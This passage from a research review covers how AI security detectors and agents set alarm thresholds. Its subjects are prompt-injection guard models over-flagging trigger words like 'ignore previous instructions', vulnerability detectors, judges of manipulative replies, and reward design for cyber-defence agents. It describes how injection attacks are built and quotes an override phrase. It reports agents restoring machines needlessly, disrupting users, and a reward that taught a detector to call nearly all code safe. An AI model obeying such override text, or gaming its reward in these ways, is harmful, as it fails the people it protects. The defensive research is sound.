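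Zhou then showed the model frightening and neutral photographs and took the average difference between its internal states for the two. Zhou had first removed pictures of disasters and damaged buildings, because the difference could otherwise have reflected the presence of rubble instead of fear. This difference is a direction, a pattern of numbers associated with fear, and using it does not require the model to feel anything.

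Adding half of this difference to the model's internal state while it assessed the buildings raised its recall to 0.757. It now called 38 buildings unsafe, and 28 of them were, so precision fell to about 0.74. The other ten were false alarms, out of 28 buildings that did not deserve the most severe rating. Subtracting the same direction stopped the model from calling any building unsafe. A random direction of the same size raised recall only to 0.324, and a direction based on happy photographs had no significant effect. Zhou could not find a usable strength for a direction based on sad photographs, so the effect might come from negative emotion in general rather than fear.

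With steering, the criterion fell from 1.354 to −0.161, and d′ fell from 1.521 to 1.028. The apparent loss of discriminability is very uncertain because the model raised no false alarms before steering. If it had wrongly called one building unsafe, the starting d′ would have been about 1.03, the same as after steering. The fall in the criterion is more secure, since the criterion would still have fallen by more than 1.2.

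Zhou also tested the effect of giving the model better information. The model normally writes a structured description of the damage, then uses it to choose a safety rating. When Zhou replaced the model's descriptions with the correct ones from the dataset, recall rose to 0.622, or 23 of the 37 unsafe buildings. The reported d′ and c imply that there were still no false alarms. With the fear direction, the model found five more unsafe buildings but raised ten false alarms.

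It is harder to say that fear lowered the amount of evidence the model needed. Steering only the description stage produced 94.4 per cent of the full effect on recall, while steering only the rating stage, with the descriptions held fixed, produced 5.6 per cent. If fear made a crack look wider to a person, they might call the building unsafe without having lowered their standard for what counts as unsafe. The same could be true of the model, and we cannot tell from c alone.

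The descriptions do not settle the question either. Adding and subtracting the fear direction both made the reported damage more severe on average, even though they moved the final ratings in opposite directions. With fear added, the building's described construction type matched the original in only 27 of 65 cases, so the intervention changed much more of the description than the severity of the damage.

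Zhou also tested a simpler alternative, lowering the threshold on the model's original probabilities until it called 38 buildings unsafe. This gave a d′ of 0.529, against 1.027 for steering with the fear direction. The lower threshold found 25 unsafe buildings, and steering found 28. A difference of three buildings is not a strong reason to prefer steering to an adjustable threshold, particularly if the operator can first calibrate the probabilities.

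### Readiness that moves by itself

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that a model's criterion can change while its sensitivity stays the same. They wrote 1,880 questions about whether a tool would help in a given situation. For example, a humidifier would help in a very dry room but make a dangerously wet one worse, so a model has to know what the tool does and consider the state of the room.

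They added a direction to the internal activity of four models to make them readier to answer yes, then trained each model to imitate its own steered copy. On new questions, all four models were readier to answer yes, and none showed a significant change in sensitivity. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 60 to 64 per cent because it had initially been too reluctant to answer yes.

The shift toward acting carried over to six other tests of whether to act or how to plan. Accuracy generally rose for models that had been too reluctant to act, and fell or stayed about the same for those that had been too ready. Mistral-Small-24B dropped the most, losing about ten percentage points on a test of when to use a tool, because it already acted in nearly every case where it should.

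Some apparent readiness to act may just be a preference for the word "yes." When Dong and colleagues reversed their questions, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the shift reversed too, which showed that the trained models had partly learned to say yes. But the models also became readier to act on two tests without yes-or-no answers, so this preference doesn't explain the whole effect. An operator of a guard model could make the same check by asking both "Is this an attack?" and "Is this harmless?" about each input. A model that answers yes to both has a preference for the word, which could be mistaken for suspicion if the operator asked only the first question.

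### What training for a security role might change

Nobody in these experiments trained a model for a security role. Gupta, Tanwisuth and Litvak changed only the instructions, Zhou changed the internal activity of a finished model, and Fukui compared finished models with unknown differences in training. But the experiment on refusals shows that cautious instructions can make a model flag more without making it much better at recognising what to flag. A higher detection rate after security training would therefore not by itself show better judgement.

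Training on labelled attacks could do more than a cautious prompt, because the labels show which cases are dangerous. When Dong and colleagues trained the same four models on correct answers to their questions, sensitivity rose in all four and accuracy on new questions rose by 17 to 24 percentage points. The criterion also moved close to neutral, but the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the other tests.

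Training on labelled examples can even make a model's judgement worse on unfamiliar material. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data, and the model became better at telling human from AI writing in newspaper articles and textbook summaries but began to get the distinction backwards on chat messages. A model trained on one kind of attack could become better at recognising that kind while misjudging others, even if every label was correct.

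## Tests of models trained to detect attacks and flawed code

Guard models against prompt injection learn from text that contains hidden instructions for an AI. Many of those instructions start with a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions". A guard model can therefore do well in training either by interpreting the instructions in a text or just by learning that the word "ignore" usually indicates an attack.

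*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) found that several guard models of the time had learned to treat words common in attacks as signs of an attack. ProtectAIv2, then one of the best, classified "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an attack. Its attention weights, which indicate how heavily a model draws on each word, peaked sharply at "ignore".

Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this over-defence. They ranked words by their frequency in attacks and in ordinary prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words with no real connection to attacks, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini used these to write 339 harmless prompts, so every flag is a false alarm. A third of the prompts contain one trigger word, a third contain two and a third contain three.

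In 2024, all four open-source guards that Li and Liu tested flagged more than 40 per cent of these prompts. Llama Guard 3 and the commercial LakeraGuard flagged far fewer but also caught fewer attacks, so they may simply have had a higher threshold for flagging a prompt.

### Unlearning a trigger word

The remedy was to train a guard on harmless uses of the same words. Li and Liu trained their own guard on 61,089 harmless prompts and 15,666 attacks, then gave it every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the guard flagged was one it had learned to treat as a sign of an attack. Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless examples containing those words and added them to the training data.

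The resulting model, InjecGuard, flagged only about 13 per cent of the NotInject prompts. Four fifths of the original training prompts were harmless, so a guard can learn the shortcut even when attacks are a minority of its training data. The shortcut depends on which words appear only in the attacks.

The improvement may not extend far beyond this test. The same language model wrote both the extra training examples and the test, using one, two or three trigger words each time. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) built a harder test around six applications, such as a travel assistant and a stock-trading assistant. Each attack is a normal request for one of the applications, then a linking sentence, then a malicious instruction. GPT-4o reworded the linking sentences to avoid obvious trigger words. The harmless prompts have the same structure but contain trigger words from NotInject and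 end with an innocent request.

A guard that only matched words would miss the attacks in this test and flag the harmless prompts. InjecGuard came close to this for the stock-trading assistant, missing 99.8 per cent of the attacks and flagging 99.1 per cent of the harmless prompts. Results were similar for four other applications, but for a Python coding assistant it missed 36 per cent of attacks and flagged only 0.9 per cent of harmless prompts.

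A reversal this complete could also come from a scoring error. The results for another guard, Fmops, raise the same doubt. It was one of the four that flagged more than 40 per cent of the NotInject prompts, but in CAPTURE it flagged nothing, harmless or hostile.

PromptGuard, a guard model from Meta, caught every attack, but it also flagged nearly every harmless prompt in five of the six applications. Its perfect detection rate therefore does not show that it can distinguish attacks from harmless prompts.

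Kholkar and Ahuja then trained guards for three of the applications on examples made the same way as the test. These guards missed at most 0.15 per cent of attacks and flagged at most 2.05 per cent of harmless prompts. They did much worse on tests made by other people, flagging about 21 per cent of the NotInject prompts and missing about 45 per cent of attacks in an outside collection. Training on harmless counterexamples reduces over-defence on similar text, but it is much less certain to help with other kinds of text.

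### Newer guards and different words

NotInject figures from September 2026 look far better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues ran the test on eight guards for *Safety Reconstructed* (2026). The table shows the share of harmless prompts each guard flagged, out of 113 per column.

| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
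| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite's false alarms rose from two prompts to twelve, which is unlikely to be chance. The other guards each flagged at most four prompts in any column, so their increases could easily be noise.

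The eight guards screen for harmful content such as violence and hate speech, not for injections, so these figures do not show that injection detectors have improved since 2024. The word "ignore" is not typical of such content. Some of the same guards did badly on harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito", which contain words that are typical of it. WildGuard flagged 23 per cent of these prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard 20 per cent, and the smaller of two Granite models 72 per cent. Words typical of the content a guard has learned to detect seem to trigger over-defence.

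The largest ShieldGemma model flagged only 2 per cent of the mosquito-style prompts. But it had one of the lowest scores for detecting harmful content at the standard threshold, so it probably just flagged few prompts of any kind.

LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues designed, flagged 12 per cent of those prompts and had the best average detection score. Most guards read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming that the text is unsafe and then that it is safe. It flags the text if the hidden words are easier to predict under the first assumption. This is a likelihood ratio test with the threshold, β, set to 1, which suits a stream where unsafe texts are as common as safe ones and false alarms are as harmful as missed unsafe texts. An operator would have to change the threshold for most real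 streams.

Using all the words should make the verdict depend less on any single phrase. LLaDA-Guard's average detection score (F1, which falls with both misses and false alarms) dropped from 0.86 to 0.79 when the same weights were used to predict the verdict word directly. Lek and colleagues did not repeat the over-defence tests with the direct method, so it is unclear how much the new method reduced false alarms.

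Most of this evidence points to word matching rather than hostile attribution, which is a judgement about ambiguous behaviour. The NotInject prompts are not ambiguous. Lek and colleagues also found that moving the phrase "credit card details" elsewhere in a request could reverse a guard's verdict, although the writer's purpose had not changed.

One of their experiments comes closer to testing how guard models judge people. They paired the same 250 safe replies with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones, and asked the guards to judge only the reply. Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points when the prompt was unsafe, and WildGuard's rose by 31. The guards may have attributed the prompt's bad intent to the replier, or they may have reacted only to the dangerous words in the prompt. Separating these explanations would require ambiguous requests with no trigger words.

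### The same code before and after a repair

A vulnerability detector can take a similar shortcut by learning what flawed code usually looks like without learning what is wrong with it. Researchers check for this with a paired test, giving the detector a flawed piece of code and the same code after its developers repaired it. The two versions often differ by only a few lines, so a detector that relies on general appearance will classify both the same way.

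Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, built a paired test called CWE-Trace from 417 flaws in the Linux kernel. In one flaw, a yes-or-no flag recorded whether a data structure was in use. Several parts of the kernel could use the structure at once, but the flag could not count them, so the kernel might free the memory too early. The repair replaced the flag with a counter. The flawed line looks normal unless the reader also checks a definition in another file.

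They summarised each model's errors with a Directional Failure Index:

index = share of flawed code called flawed − share of repaired code called safe.

If a model always gives a verdict, the index equals H + FA − 1, where H is the share of flawed samples it flags and FA is the share of repaired samples it flags. A model that flags everything scores +100 percentage points, and one that flags nothing scores −100. The index therefore measures readiness to flag, as the criterion does. It does not measure discriminability, since a perfect detector and a coin toss both score zero.

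Zibaeirad and Vieira call a small version of DeepSeek-R1 "paranoid". It scored +94.8 points and flagged 97.4 per cent of the flawed code and of the repaired code. GPT-4.1-mini, which they call "skeptical", scored −85.5 and flagged about 7 per cent of each. The two models had opposite alarm thresholds, but neither could tell flawed code from repaired code. Each model's score was similar on flaws published in 2025, after its training data ended.

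"Paranoid" is misleading here because the models judged code, not the people who wrote it. Their verdicts could also change with the question. Mistral, another small model, flagged 88 per cent of the flawed samples when asked an open question, but only 20 per cent when the question named the type of flaw to look for. Its false alarms fell about as steeply.

### What training changed

Zibaeirad and Vieira also trained three models on each of five collections of flawed and sound code, producing 15 variants. None had an overall accuracy above 50.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

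Llama 3.1 8B gives the clearest comparison, because the untrained version answered every question. On the older flaws, the untrained version had an accuracy of 49.7 per cent and an index of −41.4. Training on the VDISC collection moved the index to +86.3, with an accuracy of 49.5 per cent. Training on the PrimeVul collection moved it to −92.4, with an accuracy of 47.9 per cent. The two collections moved the index to opposite extremes, and neither made the model better at recognising a repair.

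Training raised the overall accuracy of some variants of another model, Qwen3-4B, from 12 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, mainly by teaching them to answer. The untrained model had declined to answer most of the time, and the scoring counted each refusal as an error.

Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that a model's original leaning outweighs its training and resists correction. Their results for Llama suggest otherwise, since its leaning moved a long way in both directions. They also write that training often amplified DeepSeek-R1's tendency to flag code, but all five trained variants leaned towards calling code safe. Those variants had 32 billion parameters and the untrained model they were compared with had 7 billion, so the effect of training on DeepSeek-R1 is unknown.

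These results do not fit well with the idea that training on too many threats makes a detector suspicious. In three of the five collections, the experimenters repeated the flawed examples 15 to 20 times, so that they made up roughly half of the training data, a far larger share than in real code. Yet 14 of the 15 variants leaned towards labelling code "safe".

Poor labels may partly explain why discriminability did not improve. When a repair changed several functions, the training collections often marked one as flawed and the others as safe. About 30 per cent of the training examples that Zibaeirad and Vieira could check against their own labels named the wrong type of flaw. Their findings also come from only one training method, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

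### Teaching a detector to explain itself

Writing out its reasoning might help a model detect flaws, since a model that has to explain a flaw can't rely only on how the code looks. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built two datasets with the same flawed functions but different harmless examples, using repaired versions of those functions in one and unrelated normal functions in the other. They trained each model on one dataset at a time, either to give only a verdict or to write out its reasoning first.

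Models trained on unrelated normal code, without written reasoning, appeared competent when the test also used unrelated normal code. Qwen3-8B found 84 per cent of the flaws and flagged 23 per cent of the normal functions. But when the harmless functions were repaired versions of flawed ones, all five models flagged 94 to 95 per cent of them. The models had learned to recognise the kind of function that tends to have flaws, which Huang and colleagues call the "semantic trap".

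The 94 per cent figure may be too high. The two datasets share their flawed functions, but Qwen3-8B found 84 per cent of them in one test and 97 per cent in the other, possibly because the datasets were split differently into training and test data and the model had already seen some of the flawed functions in training. It would then also have recognised their nearly identical repaired versions.

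With written reasoning, the models flagged only 40 to 65 per cent of the repaired functions, but the share of flaws they found also fell, from about 97 per cent to between 46 and 69 per cent. By the formulas for d′ and c, Qwen3-8B's criterion rose from −1.77 to −0.29, which means it needed much more evidence to flag a function. Its d′ fell from 0.37 to 0.10, and d′ fell in the other four models too. False alarms dropped because reasoning made the models less ready to flag, not because their judgement improved.

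Reasoning did make the models less sensitive to superficial changes in code. Huang and colleagues renamed variables, added comments and inserted lines that never run, none of which affects whether code is flawed. Detection scores fell by 4 to 7 points for models without reasoning and by at most about 1 point for models with it. The models without reasoning were therefore relying partly on irrelevant details of the text, a mistake similar to reacting to the word "ignore".

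Huang and colleagues also measured Qwen3-8B's performance before training. The untrained model, reasoning in its usual way, flagged 28 per cent of flawed functions and 25 per cent of repaired ones. After training with reasoning on pairs of flawed and repaired functions, it flagged 49 and 43 per cent. Its threshold had fallen, but d′ barely rose, from 0.10 to 0.16. Training with unrelated normal code in place of the repaired functions raised d′ from 0.23 to 0.91 on a test that also used unrelated normal code. Security training therefore helped the model distinguish flawed code from unrelated normal code, but did little to help it tell whether a particular flaw was still there.

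### Rewarding the right explanation

Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, show that a reward can make a detector miss more flaws without anyone intending it. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on flawed code and its repaired versions. When the reward gave a point for naming the right type of flaw and took a point away for a wrong answer, the model learned to call nearly all code safe.

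A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the model puts the chance of a flaw at p, would name the right type with probability a if there were one, and loses a point for reporting a flaw in sound code. Calling the code safe is right with probability 1 − p, and naming a flaw is right with probability p × a. Naming a flaw is therefore the better choice only when p exceeds 1 / (1 + a). If the model names the right type a quarter of the time, it should call the code safe unless it is at least 80 per cent sure that there is a flaw. The difficulty of naming the flaw raises the threshold even if the model does not underestimate the danger.

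A reward for a plain "flawed" or "safe" verdict also failed, because it rewarded lucky guesses. The untrained model correctly called the code flawed in 138 of 400 sampled answers, but named the right type of flaw in only 16 of those. In nine of the 16, its explanation was unrelated to the real flaw.

Li and colleagues got better results from rewards that depended on the explanation. Before training, Qwen3-4B found the known flaw in 8.6 per cent of flawed samples and wrongly reported it in 4.9 per cent of repaired ones, a d′ of 0.29. They first trained it on examples of reasoning that another model had checked, which raised these shares to 17.3 and 5.4 per cent and d′ to 0.67. Reinforcement learning then raised the shares to 26.0 and 10.0 per cent. By this calculation, d′ stayed about the same, at 0.64, while the criterion fell from 1.28 to 0.96.

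So training can improve a model's ability to tell flawed code from repaired code when the examples explain the flaw correctly. The scoring was lenient on false alarms, though, because it counted an answer on repaired code as correct even if the model reported some other flaw. Even the larger models in the study missed flaws much more often than they reported them in repaired code. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, reported the flaw in neither version for 72 per cent of pairs and in both for only 3.6 per cent.

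All these models are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so their error rates are poor evidence of how those systems behave. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* gave false-positive rates of 15 to 46 per cent for general frontier models, but these rates count unconfirmed reports of flaws, so they are not comparable with the share of repaired code that a model flags. They also go out of date quickly, because each new generation of models can differ in both discriminability and threshold.

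### Judges asked to find hidden intentions

Unlike flawed code, manipulative text may have a motive behind it that a detector could misread. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether detectors could recognise "hidden intentions" in language models' replies. Their ten types include undisclosed advertising, emotional manipulation and false claims of consensus. They built a labelled test set, half of it manipulative, by instructing two small models to include such behaviour in some replies and not in others.

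They first tried classifiers that turn each reply into a list of numbers and learn which numbers are associated with manipulation. When the topic changed, detection became much worse for several of the ten types. The classifiers also often flagged harmless replies because they shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones, much as the guard models did with the word "ignore".

Language models acting as judges did better, especially when they were told which type of manipulation to look for. GPT-4.1 then flagged 10 per cent of harmless replies and missed 12 per cent of manipulative ones. It flagged 19 per cent and missed 20 per cent when asked only whether a reply contained any hidden intention. The table shows results for four judges asked this general question, with d′ and c calculated from their average error rates.

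| Judge | Harmless replies flagged | Manipulative replies missed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3% | 52% | 1.83 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 27% | 1.89 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 20% | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 2% | 1.64 | −1.23 |

Srivastav and colleagues describe o3 and Claude Opus 4 as having opposite weaknesses. The calculation is rough because it pools ten types of manipulation, but it suggests that the two models were about equally good at telling manipulative replies from harmless ones and differed mainly in how readily they flagged replies. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 mostly because it required stronger evidence of manipulation before flagging a reply.

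Claude Opus 4's result is the best candidate for hostile attribution among these tests. It reported a hidden intention in two thirds of the harmless replies, and a judge that can follow an argument is less likely to be reacting only to vocabulary. But when the question named a single type of manipulation, it flagged only 15 per cent of harmless replies. Asking whether a text hides any bad intention encourages an accusation, as asking young children a yes-or-no question about whether a character was mean may do. Some of the flagged replies may also have contained manipulation that the labels did not record. And because the judges gave only a verdict, we can't tell whether Claude Opus 4 thought manipulation was likely or flagged it on a slight suspicion.

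Qwen QwQ-32B also tended to flag replies. When asked the general question, it flagged half of the harmless replies and missed only 9 per cent of the manipulative ones. Yet Srivastav and colleagues found that, in its written reasoning, it often explained manipulative replies away as harmless.

Whatever their cause, false alarms would outnumber correct flags if the judge monitored real conversations. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common the targeted replies are, and half the replies in the test were manipulative. When GPT-4.1 looked for overly cautious replies in that test, its precision was 82 per cent. If only 5 per cent of replies were overly cautious, the same error rates would give a precision of about 19 per cent.

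If one reply in 100 were manipulative, about 14 per cent of o3's flags would be correct with the general question, compared with 4 per cent of GPT-4.1's and 1.5 per cent of Claude Opus 4's. GPT-4.1 flagged 19 per cent of harmless replies in the test. For half of its flags to be correct at that base rate, it would have to flag no more than 0.8 per cent of harmless replies while still catching 80 per cent of the manipulative ones.

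## What reward design does to cyber-defence agents in simulated networks

A cyber-defence agent acts directly on the network, so a badly chosen reward can teach it to interrupt legitimate users' work. Guard models and vulnerability detectors only label their input, and somebody else decides how to respond.

Much of the research uses CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition in which teams trained agents to defend a simulated factory network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the network's three parts: user computers, the servers that support them, and an operational section whose main server keeps the factory running. The attacker starts with control of one user computer and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server.

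At each step of training, the agent receives 52 bits of information, four for each machine. Two of the four show whether someone has scanned or exploited the machine, and the other two show the attacker's level of access (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*). Because this information is incomplete, the agent can't be certain where the attacker is.

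The agent then picks one of 145 actions. It can monitor the whole network, analyse one machine closely, remove an intruder from a machine, restore a machine to a clean state, or place a decoy service that slows the attacker. Removal fails once the intruder has administrator access, but restoring still works. The simulator carries out both sides' moves and returns a reward, but doesn't indicate which restores were necessary. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to higher total rewards more likely.

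### When a restore pays

The CAGE 2 rewards are all zero or negative. At every step, the agent loses 0.1 points for each ordinary computer and 1 point for each server on which the attacker has administrator access, and 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The agent also loses 1 point each time it restores a machine. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) explains that this penalty represents the disruption to legitimate users.

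Suppose the agent puts the chance that the attacker controls a machine at p. Restoring it costs 1 point either way, and saves the later penalties only if the attacker is there. It therefore pays when

p > 1 / (penalty per step × steps of attacker control prevented).

This is the general threshold rule with CAGE 2's costs filled in. The table gives the probability needed to justify a restore.

| Machine | 5 steps prevented | 20 steps | 50 steps |
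|---|---|---|---|
| User computer (0.1 per step) | never pays | 50% | 20% |
| Server (1 per step) | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Operational server under disruption (11 per step) | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

An agent that follows these rewards should tolerate a probable intruder on a user computer late in an episode, but restore a server on slight suspicion. The table doesn't account for the agent being limited to one action per step, or for restores that fail. It also leaves out that the attacker reaches the servers through user computers, which makes restoring one more valuable than it appears in the table.

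The reward function does not penalise the agent for trying to remove an intruder who may not exist, so any suspicion justifies an attempt unless another action would be more useful at that step. In a real office, stopping the wrong program could interrupt someone's work.

Faults in the simulator can also distort what an agent learns. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the CAGE 2 penalty, and that the agent's observations sometimes did not show an intrusion. Both faults could teach an agent to defend too little.

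### Changing the size of the penalties

In their 2023 study, Bates and colleagues retrained the competition's winning agent with altered rewards, 15 times for each version. One version divided every penalty by ten, which leaves all the thresholds in the table unchanged because only the ratios between penalties matter to an ideal learner.

Shrinking the penalties hardly changed the final scores against an attacker that knew the network's layout, but against one that had to explore, the average score over 100 steps fell from −17.0 to −43.7. With every penalty multiplied by ten instead, the average was −17.2. An agent can therefore behave badly because its algorithm learns poorly from small numbers, even if the reward implies sensible thresholds.

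The team also tried giving agents 0.1 or 1 point for each step that would otherwise have earned zero. This did not significantly improve their performance against either attacker, but the agents did not start avoiding scans to collect the bonus.

### Simple rewards and the use of restores

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared detailed rewards with simple ones that depend only on whether the network is safe. Their main simulator was Yawning Titan, in which they set up abstract networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines in a line. The agent could scan the network, restore a machine or, in the larger version of the task, place a decoy. They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward, network size and order of moves.

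Total reward can't be used to compare agents trained on different rewards, because each reward uses a different scale. Each agent's score was therefore based on the largest number of machines the attacker held at any point in each step. This includes intrusions that the agent repairs before the simulator calculates the reward. The table shows averages for the version with decoys.

| Reward at each step | Compromised machines | Worst 5% of episodes | In the 50-machine network |
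|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if none compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 2.16 | 6.58 |
| +1 if none compromised | 2.69 | 2.87 | 9.75 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 | 16.06 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | 17.78 |
| −1 if all compromised | 10.29 | 10.90 | 26.76 |

The two rewards given for a clean network worked much better than the others, and they also outperformed them under a second learning algorithm. The reward that only penalises total defeat did worst, probably because agents rarely trigger it as they improve and so have little to learn from.

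Bates and colleagues also conclude that simple rewards can make agents use disruptive actions, such as restoring a machine, more sparingly, even when the reward doesn't penalise those actions. Their evidence comes from MiniCAGE, a corrected version of CAGE 2. Agents restored a machine on 66 of 100 steps when they were rewarded for confining the attacker to the user computers, and on 75 when they were also penalised for disruption of the operational server. With the standard CAGE 2 reward, which penalises restores, they restored a machine on 86 steps.

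The difference is smaller if we count removals too, because the agents with simple rewards removed suspected intruders more often. Restores and removals together took up 82, 86 and 89 steps. Agents with the standard reward mostly restored the support servers, while those with simple rewards mostly restored user computers. That fits the thresholds above, where a user computer has to be under the attacker's control for more than ten steps before restoring it can increase the total reward.

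A bigger problem is that the agents trained on the standard reward scored poorly on it, averaging about −99 points per 100 steps. The retrained competition winner in the 2023 study, which had more training and a built-in rule for choosing decoys, averaged −16 against the same attacker. Since each restore loses a point, it can't have averaged more than 16 restores per 100 steps, less than a quarter of the number in the simple-reward group that restored less often. An explicit penalty for restoring can therefore produce far more restraint than the MiniCAGE comparison suggests, if training succeeds.

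The security results in MiniCAGE are mixed as well. The simplest reward gave the lowest average number of compromised machines, 1.29 compared with 1.41 for the standard reward. But in the worst 5 per cent of episodes, the simplest reward gave 3.11 compared with 2.02, and the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03. An operator who cares mainly about that server might prefer the standard reward.

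In Yawning Titan, the same simple reward could produce constant restores or almost none, depending on who moved first in each step. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on the two best rewards restored a machine on all 100 steps, compared with 81 for agents penalised for each restore. When the agent moved first, those trained on the simplest reward placed decoys on 99 steps and almost never restored a machine. When the order of moves was random, they restored one on 59 steps.

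### Rewards written by a language model

A reward can also make an agent act without any sign of an attack. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write rewards for a more "proactive" defender. In their simulator, Cyberwheel, the agent could place or remove a decoy, or do nothing.

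The original reward, based on expert advice, subtracted 20 points for placing a decoy and none for inaction. Claude's first version added 20 points for a decoy and subtracted 5 for inaction, with smaller recurring amounts for each. Before the agent considered any evidence, a decoy was therefore worth 25 points more than waiting, compared with 20 points less under the original reward. The decision threshold was effectively below zero, since the agent gained by placing a decoy even if there was no chance of an attack. A second version subtracted 5 points for either choice.

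The study also varied how heavily the reward counted the attacker's moves, using "stealthy" and "aggressive" settings. The attacker behaved the same way in both, so a change in the agent's behaviour could not be a response to different attacks. With Claude's first reward, the share of decoys among the agent's actions rose from 35.1 per cent in the stealthy setting to 39.5 per cent in the aggressive one, but with the second reward it fell from 34.2 to 22.4 per cent. The study ran one experiment for each combination, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

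More decoys did not mean better protection. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how many steps passed before the attacker first did damage, using the number exceeded in 95 per cent of episodes. This was 11 to 13 steps for the agent rewarded for placing decoys and 15 to 18 for the best agent in each setting. Each figure depends on the two or three worst of the 50 test episodes per combination. Decoys are also a mild intervention, because placing one needlessly does not lock anyone out.

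### The missing quiet network

In the 2026 study, Yawning Titan's attacker struck on 90 per cent of steps and always succeeded. When the attacker moved first, the agent had to act before seeing the result. The detailed reward deducted half a point for a restore and at least one point for a compromised machine, so a blind restore was worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack was above 50 per cent. At 90 per cent, restoring at every step is sensible, and only about ten restores in 100 are needless.

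If the attacker struck on 1 per cent of steps, the same habit would produce 99 needless restores for each useful one. The agent would still receive the full 100 points for a clean network and a perfect independent score, because neither measure counts needless restores. The study did not test this case, although it is much closer to an ordinary working day.

CAGE 2 includes a test against Sleep, an attacker that does nothing. Almost all the submitted agents scored exactly zero on it, which means they never restored a machine. Kiely and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents recognised there was no threat. The agents that Bates and colleagues trained in 2023 also scored zero, although they had trained only against active attackers. This is good evidence that constant attacks in training do not always make an agent restore machines needlessly. However, removals and decoys carry no penalty,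 so an agent could have used them throughout the test and still scored zero.

The quiet test is harder when more harmless activity looks suspicious. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes a "green agent" in the CAGE simulator that imitates users and generates false positives for the defender. The CAGE 2 reward reflects those users' losses only through a flat penalty for each restore, which is the same for wiping a spare workstation as for wiping the server that runs the factory.

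Simulated users can add many false alarms. The dataset *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* includes periods with no attacker on the network. For each type of attack step that the system tracked, the chance of a false detection per time step was 1.7 per cent without simulated users and 3.3 per cent with them. If a defender tracked 30 types of attack step and the errors were independent, it would falsely detect at least one in about 40 per cent of time steps without users and 63 per cent with them.

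CAGE Challenge 4, a later version with several cooperating defenders, gives users a larger role. Their ordinary work raises false alerts by design, and the reward penalises defenders when users lose work or can't reach services. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) compared the actions of a leading defender called KEEP with the true state of the network. On average over time, the attacker was present on 18.9 per cent of the machines that KEEP could act on, so compromise was still common.

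KEEP made 77 restores per 500-step episode, of which 45.6 per cent were on compromised machines, so about 42 were needless. It also made 103 removals, of which only 24.1 per cent were on compromised machines, little better than picking machines at random. The agent loses a point for each restore but has no such penalty for a removal, so the pattern is consistent with an agent that removes on less evidence than it restores. The two actions also suit different stages of an attack, which may explain some of the difference.

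The overall score is a poor measure of this kind of error. Rice and colleagues added a rule that had access to the true state of the network and ordered restores only on compromised machines. The share of restores that hit a compromised machine rose to 65.2 per cent, but the score did not change detectably, because the combined system also made about 37 more restores and was penalised for each.

Counting an agent's commands can also overstate what it did. The simulator discards any command sent to a defender that is still busy, but it still penalises discarded restores. When the researchers switched off KEEP's check for busy defenders, KEEP ordered 181 restores per episode, 103 of which never happened.

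In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 25 specialists to write guidance for people who build these simulators. They warn that without simulated users, an agent may learn to defend well while seriously disrupting normal traffic. They recommend adding harmless anomalies realistic enough to interfere with detection, based on real logs where possible.

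The same guidance recommends simple rewards, citing work by Bates and colleagues, who also helped write the guidance. These two recommendations need to be followed together. Hicks and colleagues define the goal of defence as limiting the attacker while keeping normal operations going, but a reward for having no compromised machines covers only limiting the attacker. An agent trained on that reward would not learn restraint from the addition of simulated users, because interrupting them would not lower its reward.

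### Why a needless restore does not reveal a belief about intent

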